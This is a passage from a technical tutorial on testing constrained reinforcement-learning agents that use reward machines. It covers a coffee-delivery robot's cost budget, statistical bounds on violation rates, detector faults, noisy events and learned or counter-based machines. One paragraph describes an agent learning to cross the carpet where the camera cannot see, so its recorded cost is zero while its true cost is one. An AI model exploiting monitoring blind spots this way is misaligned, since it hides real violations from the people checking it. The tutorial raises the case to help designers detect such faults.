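The bounds also assume that the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs stay fixed, although Zuo and Stradi let rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. If someone waxes the floor after the agent has moved 10,000 times from a certain square, the agent needs another 10,000 moves from there before its average slip rate is halfway to the new probability. Its confidence intervals may exclude the true value throughout. If someone lays a second carpet along the top row, the long route is no longer safe, so an agent that uses it as its fallback can exceed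 the budget starting with the next delivery.

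## Testing the agent and finding faults in the events or the machine

The guarantees assume that events are detected correctly and that the building doesn't change, so a designer still has to test the trained agent. A good score is weak evidence by itself, because it usually comes from the same detector and machine used in training.

### What to measure

The designer should stop the learning, switch off exploration and run the agent on new episodes. Four numbers matter, and all but the last come from these test runs:

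- the average return
- the average cost per episode, in the same units as the budget
- the share of runs with any violation
- the total cost over the whole of training

An average cost of 0.4 can come from one crossing each in 40% of runs or four crossings each in 10% of runs, so the designer also needs the share of runs with a violation.

The total over training matters when the robot learns in a real building, since a good final policy doesn't undo earlier crossings.

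### Safety Gym and its successor

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 and no longer maintains it. A group at Peking University released a maintained successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. It keeps the Goal, Button and Push tasks and adds others, including tasks where a robot runs under a speed limit and tasks where it observes its surroundings through a camera.

At every step, the environment reports a cost separately from the reward. In Safety Gym's default settings, the cost is 1 if the robot is in a danger zone or touching something it should avoid, even if it does several forbidden things at once, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps. The usual limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, so one slow drive through a danger zone can use up the whole limit.

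The standard Goal, Button and Push tasks and the speed limits don't need a reward machine, because their costs don't depend on history. In a few of the successor's camera tasks, objects gradually fade from view, so memory helps the robot. But the robot has to remember positions, and a recurrent network suits that better than a machine with a few states.

Testing a CMDPRM therefore requires added rules. To check whether such a rule needs a machine, the designer can look for two runs in which the robot makes the same move from the same observed state but incurs different costs.

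### Comparisons that isolate each part

A CMDPRM agent may do well because of the machine state, the machine's reward, the machine's cost or the adjustable λ. Removing one part at a time shows which is responsible.

| Agent | What changes | What a worse result shows |
|---|---|---|
| No machine state | The agent sees only the environment state, but the machine still gives out reward and cost | The agent needs the memory |
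| Reward machine only | Cost depends on the latest move alone, so every step onto the carpet costs 1 | The cost needs history |
| Constraint machine only | Reward depends on the latest move alone, so every entry into the office earns 1 | The reward needs history |
| Fixed penalty | The agent maximises reward minus p times cost, for a range of values of p | Adjusting λ to the budget helps |

The full machine should score every agent in the tests, whatever the agent trained on. The agents should also use the same learning algorithm and have the same number of real steps and updates, because counterfactual experience adds updates as well as data.

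On the coffee grid, running the agent without a machine state shows that the state saves time but isn't necessary for safety, which a designer who tested only the full agent would not discover. The full agent's six-action route goes down from the top-left square before the pick-up and right from it afterwards. An agent without a machine state can't follow that route, because it can't tell the two visits apart. It can instead circle the grid clockwise, passing through the office and over the carpet without coffee, picking up the coffee, and returning to the office by the top row. This takes eight actions, so the return from the start is 0.478 instead of 0.590, but the constraint cost is still zero.

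### How many test episodes to run

Suppose the budget is 0.4, each run has at most one violation, and 36% of the test runs have one. The true rate may still be above 0.4. An approximate one-sided 95% upper bound on it is

p + 1.645 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of episodes.

| Measured rate | Episodes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 100 | 0.44 |
| 0.36 | 390 | 0.40 |
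| 0.36 | 1,000 | 0.385 |
| 0.39 | 1,000 | 0.415 |
| 0.39 | 6,500 | 0.40 |

A good constrained learner uses almost all of its budget, so checking that it stays within the budget takes thousands of test episodes. Training the agent with a slightly stricter budget than the one used in testing means fewer test episodes are needed.

If an episode can cost more than 1, the formula needs the standard deviation of the cost in place of √(p(1 − p)). A robot that crosses four times in 9% of episodes also has an average cost of 0.36, but its standard deviation is 1.14 instead of 0.48. After 1,000 episodes the upper bound is about 0.42, so the test doesn't show that the robot meets the budget.

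The formula fails when the test finds no violations, because it then gives an upper bound of 0. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of 300 episodes in a row without a violation would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 violation-free episodes still allow a rate of about 1%, and n violation-free episodes allow about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one episode in 10,000 has a violation takes about 30,000 violation-free episodes.

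Choosing the agent by its test score also biases that score. Suppose a designer saves 20 policies during training, all with a true rate of 0.44, and tests each for 100 episodes. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 0.35 on average. The designer should choose a policy with one set of episodes and measure its cost with another.

Testing one trained policy reveals little about the next policy that the same method will produce. If five training runs give policies with costs of 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.39 and 0.42, the upper bound on the method's average cost is about 0.405, however many test episodes the designer runs for each policy. The designer can tighten this bound only by doing more training runs.

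### Faults that a good score hides

If the detector misses 20% of carpet crossings, a recorded cost of 0.4 corresponds to a true cost of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Running more test episodes doesn't correct this underestimate, because the detector has the same miss rate in all of them.

The remedy is to measure the miss rate separately and lower the budget to compensate. With a known miss rate of 20%, a recorded budget of 0.32 keeps the true cost at 0.4. But the measured miss rate is an estimate. If a person watches 50 real crossings and the detector misses ten of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. At 33%, a recorded cost of 0.4 means a true cost of 0.6, and the safe recorded budget is about 0.27.

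An average miss rate can also mislead once the agent starts learning. Suppose the camera misses a fifth of crossings because it can't see one edge of the carpet. An agent that learns to cross there every time has a recorded cost of 0 and a true cost of 1. The designer should therefore measure the miss rate on the trained agent's runs, and again after retraining.

A missed coffee pick-up does more damage. Here the detector misses it on the short route and detects everything else correctly:

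| Step | True events | Detected events | True next state | Recorded next state | True (reward, cost) | Recorded (reward, cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | none | none | u₀ | u₀ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Down, onto the coffee square | coffee | none | u₁ | u₀ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Right, onto the carpet | carpet | carpet | u₁ | u₀ | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Right, into the office | office | office | end | u₀ | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

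The machine records neither the violation nor the delivery. The run doesn't end, so the robot sets off to fetch coffee again, and the machine stays in the wrong state until it detects another pick-up.

With this fault, the robot is on the coffee square after the second step while the machine is in u₀, a pair that never occurs when the detector works. The agent has no experience of that pair, so its behaviour there is arbitrary. A program can list the impossible pairs in advance and stop the robot, or ask for help, when one appears.

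False alarms have the opposite effect. If the coffee detector wrongly fires on 1% of steps, a robot that walks for 100 steps without coffee has a 63% chance of moving the machine to u₁. The machine then records costs for harmless crossings, and the robot may earn a reward without delivering coffee.

### Working with uncertain events

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the problem as one of partial observability, in which the agent cannot see the true machine state and has only evidence about it. The paper shows that naive approaches have pitfalls. One common naive approach is thresholding, which treats an event as certain once its probability passes a fixed value.

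The alternative is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each machine state. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee. The detector is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. When it fires, the probability of coffee is only about 65%, because the 106 other squares produce so many false alarms. If b(u) is the current belief and P(σ) is the probability that the set of events σ occurred, the new belief is

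b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(σ), over all u and σ with δ_u(u, σ) = u′

After one detection, the belief that the robot has coffee is therefore about 0.65. Parac and colleagues calculate reward as an average over the belief, and the same formula works for cost:

expected cost = Σ_u Σ_σ b(u) P(σ) δ_c(u, σ)

A step onto the carpet at that point would have an expected cost of 0.65. But the update treats every detection as new evidence, so if the robot stays on the same square for two more steps and the detector keeps firing, the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this, but with a budget the error would go directly into the recorded cost. The 2024 paper corrects for it with a recurrent network, which needs perfectly labelled events during training.

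Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, also learns the machine. It draws ten possible event sequences from each uncertain record, weights them, and searches for a simple machine that explains the sequences carrying most of the weight. It learns a new machine when the belief at the end of a run too often differs from the actual outcome. The method assumes the agent always knows for certain whether a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

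The tests of Prob-IRM used three office tasks and three tasks of touching coloured balls in a given order, with event detections that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In most tests, only the first event of the task was noisy. Prob-IRM usually did about as well as an agent with a hand-written reward machine, though it took longer to train. A method that learned machines without allowing for noise did well on the office tasks when detection was perfect and much worse when it wasn't. An agent with a recurrent network instead of a machine failed at every office task.

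When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, false alarms gradually raised the estimated probability that the task was finished, which ended some runs early. The learned machine's structure slowed this rise.

When detections were right 80% of the time, agents did well at visiting up to three locations in order, worse with four and very badly with five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free records of a successful run become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

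The noise levels are milder than they sound. Under the paper's formula, a sensor that is about 99.5% accurate gives coffee detections that are right 80% of the time on the 108-square grid. Such a sensor misses only one real pick-up in 200, so these experiments mainly test false alarms, although missed events are the greater danger to a cost budget. A harder test used trained classifiers as detectors, with average accuracy scores (F1) from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. In this test, both the learned and the hand-written machine led to suboptimal behaviour.

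### Learning the machine from experience

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that starts with a guess at the reward machine and trains an agent with it. Whenever the rewards in a run contradict the guess, the algorithm stores that run and looks for the smallest machine consistent with all stored runs. Finding the smallest machine is computationally hard (the decision version is NP-complete), so the experiments used a faster method that doesn't guarantee the smallest one.

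In one experiment, which comes close to testing a safety rule, a simulated car had to stop for exactly one time unit at junctions on ordinary roads and not stop on priority roads. It earned a reward only if it reached its destination without breaking either rule. The algorithm found optimal policies within 100,000 steps, while two methods without a machine earned almost no reward after two million. In an office grid, the algorithm needed 150,000 steps, while the other methods reached only 60% of the best reward in 200,000.

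Xu and colleagues prove that the version that finds the smallest machine converges to an optimal policy if episodes can last at least

2^(|S|+1) (m + 1) − 1

steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and m is the number of machine states. For the coffee grid, with six squares and three machine states including the end, that is 511 steps. For a grid of 100 squares it is about 10³¹, so the theorem says little about practical training.

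The same procedure could learn from pairs of reward and cost if something measures the cost at each step. But a learner discovers a rule only by breaking it. For example, a robot that has never carried coffee over the carpet has no data to show that doing so has a cost.

A learned machine may also be correct only in the environment where the agent learned it. In the car experiment, the learned machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every event sequence possible on that map. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can reach only through the coffee room. Their method would learn a machine that rewards entering the office and ignores whether the robot has coffee. If someone opened a second door to the office, that machine would reward the robot for arriving without coffee. A learned machine could omit a safety rule in the same way.

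Noisy rewards cause a different problem, because a learner designed for exact rewards adds states to fit random variation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) let each edge output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. The learner is given a limit on the noise and accepts a machine if every observed reward is within that limit of the machine's average output at that step.

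They ran each method ten times on a mining task with fluctuating ore prices and on a farming task. Their algorithm learned optimal policies in both. Xu and colleagues' algorithm ran out of time because it kept inferring larger reward machines. A third method, which replayed runs to average out the noise, was slower on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same run rarely happened twice.

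Two of their assumptions need care when the output is a cost. First, if one output ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0 to 1, the learner may be unable to tell them apart, although their averages may be 0.15 and 0.5. Merging them could hide a serious risk among minor ones. Second, they count two machines whose average outputs always match as equivalent. That is enough for a budget on average cost but not for a limit on every run, because a steady cost of 0.5 has the same average as an even chance of a cost of 0 or 1.

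The algorithm in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) does not require a list of events. It looks for cases where the same move from the same state earned different rewards, then solves an optimisation problem to find which earlier moves explain the difference. On four office tasks, the total solving time was about 0.1, 0.6, 4,200 and 12,000 seconds. The method needs discrete states and exact rewards.

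Solving was much faster when rewards arrived throughout the task. In a small cooking world, it took 4 seconds with a reward at each stage and 1,103 seconds when the agent received the same total at the end. A separate cost signal might help similarly, because it would distinguish histories that the reward doesn't.

These experiments show that an agent can cope with some noise, or learn a reward machine, well enough to earn reward. None of them had a separate cost or a budget, so it is unknown how far the agent would exceed a budget in the process.

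### When a finite machine is not enough

Reward machines can count only to a fixed number, which isn't always enough. Suppose a robot may deliver a coffee only if there is an open order. If at most 20 orders can be open at once, 21 states are enough to track them, but if there is no maximum, no finite machine works.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each transition can raise or lower a counter and can depend on whether the counter is zero. The rule about orders then needs one state and one counter. An order adds 1 to the counter and a delivery subtracts 1, unless the counter is already zero, in which case the delivery leaves it unchanged and incurs a cost of 1. Bester's master's thesis of the same title (2024) gives a similar task, fetching a coffee for each person in the office. With two or more counters, such a machine can express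 any rule that a computer program can check.

Counters make a rule shorter to write but not necessarily easier to learn, because the agent still needs a value for every count it might meet. In episodes of at most 500 steps with one order per step, the counter can reach 500, so a table of Q-values is about as large as it would be for a finite machine that counts to 500.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a stack, a list where the machine can add or remove items only at the top. A stack suits rules about reversing a sequence, such as requiring a robot to leave a damaged building by the route it took in. The machine adds each move to the stack as the robot enters and removes it as the robot retraces that move. A finite machine would need a different state for every possible route, and there are over a million routes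 of ten moves in four directions.

The agent often needs to see only the top of the stack, because the last recorded move determines the next move back. In mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, an agent that saw only the top item learned to find the treasure and retrace its route every time. An agent that saw the whole stack learned to do this only in the smallest maze, as did an agent with a counting machine, which had to encode the route as a huge number.

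An agent that sees only the top item of the stack may not have enough information to stay within a cost budget. Of two robots with the same top item, one may have two moves left and the other fifty, so their expected future costs would be very different. Varricchione and colleagues give a check for whether the hidden part of the stack affects the best reward, and a designer would need to repeat it for cost. Their experiments, like those on counting machines, measured only reward.

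### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People see more violations than the log records | The detector misses events, or the agent has found a blind spot | Have a person label some of the trained agent's runs and compare |
| The log contains an impossible pair, such as the coffee square with u₀ | The detector missed an event that changes the machine state | Run the true events through the machine and find the first step where the states differ |
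| The robot repeats a task it has finished | The machine is stuck in an earlier state | The same replay, starting from the last completed stage |
| A robot that stands still incurs costs | False alarms, or a label that counts staying as entering | Log all events while the robot doesn't move |
| λ keeps rising | No policy meets the budget, or false alarms alone exceed it | Measure the recorded cost of the safest known policy |
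| Saved policies alternate between high and low cost | λ is cycling | Test several policies in a row and average their costs |
| Measured cost is well above Q_c at the start of a run | The learner underestimates cost, or the two use different discounting | Recalculate both with the same discount factor on real episodes |
| Removing the machine state makes no difference | The rule doesn't need history, or the environment state already reveals it | Look for identical moves with different costs |
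| A learned machine keeps gaining states | Noise in the events or the rewards | Repeat the same run and see whether the record changes |
| A learned machine lacks a known rule | The training data contain no violation of it | Feed the machine a hand-written sequence that breaks the rule |
| Cost rises after months of use | The building or the detector has changed | Repeat the original test runs and compare events square by square |
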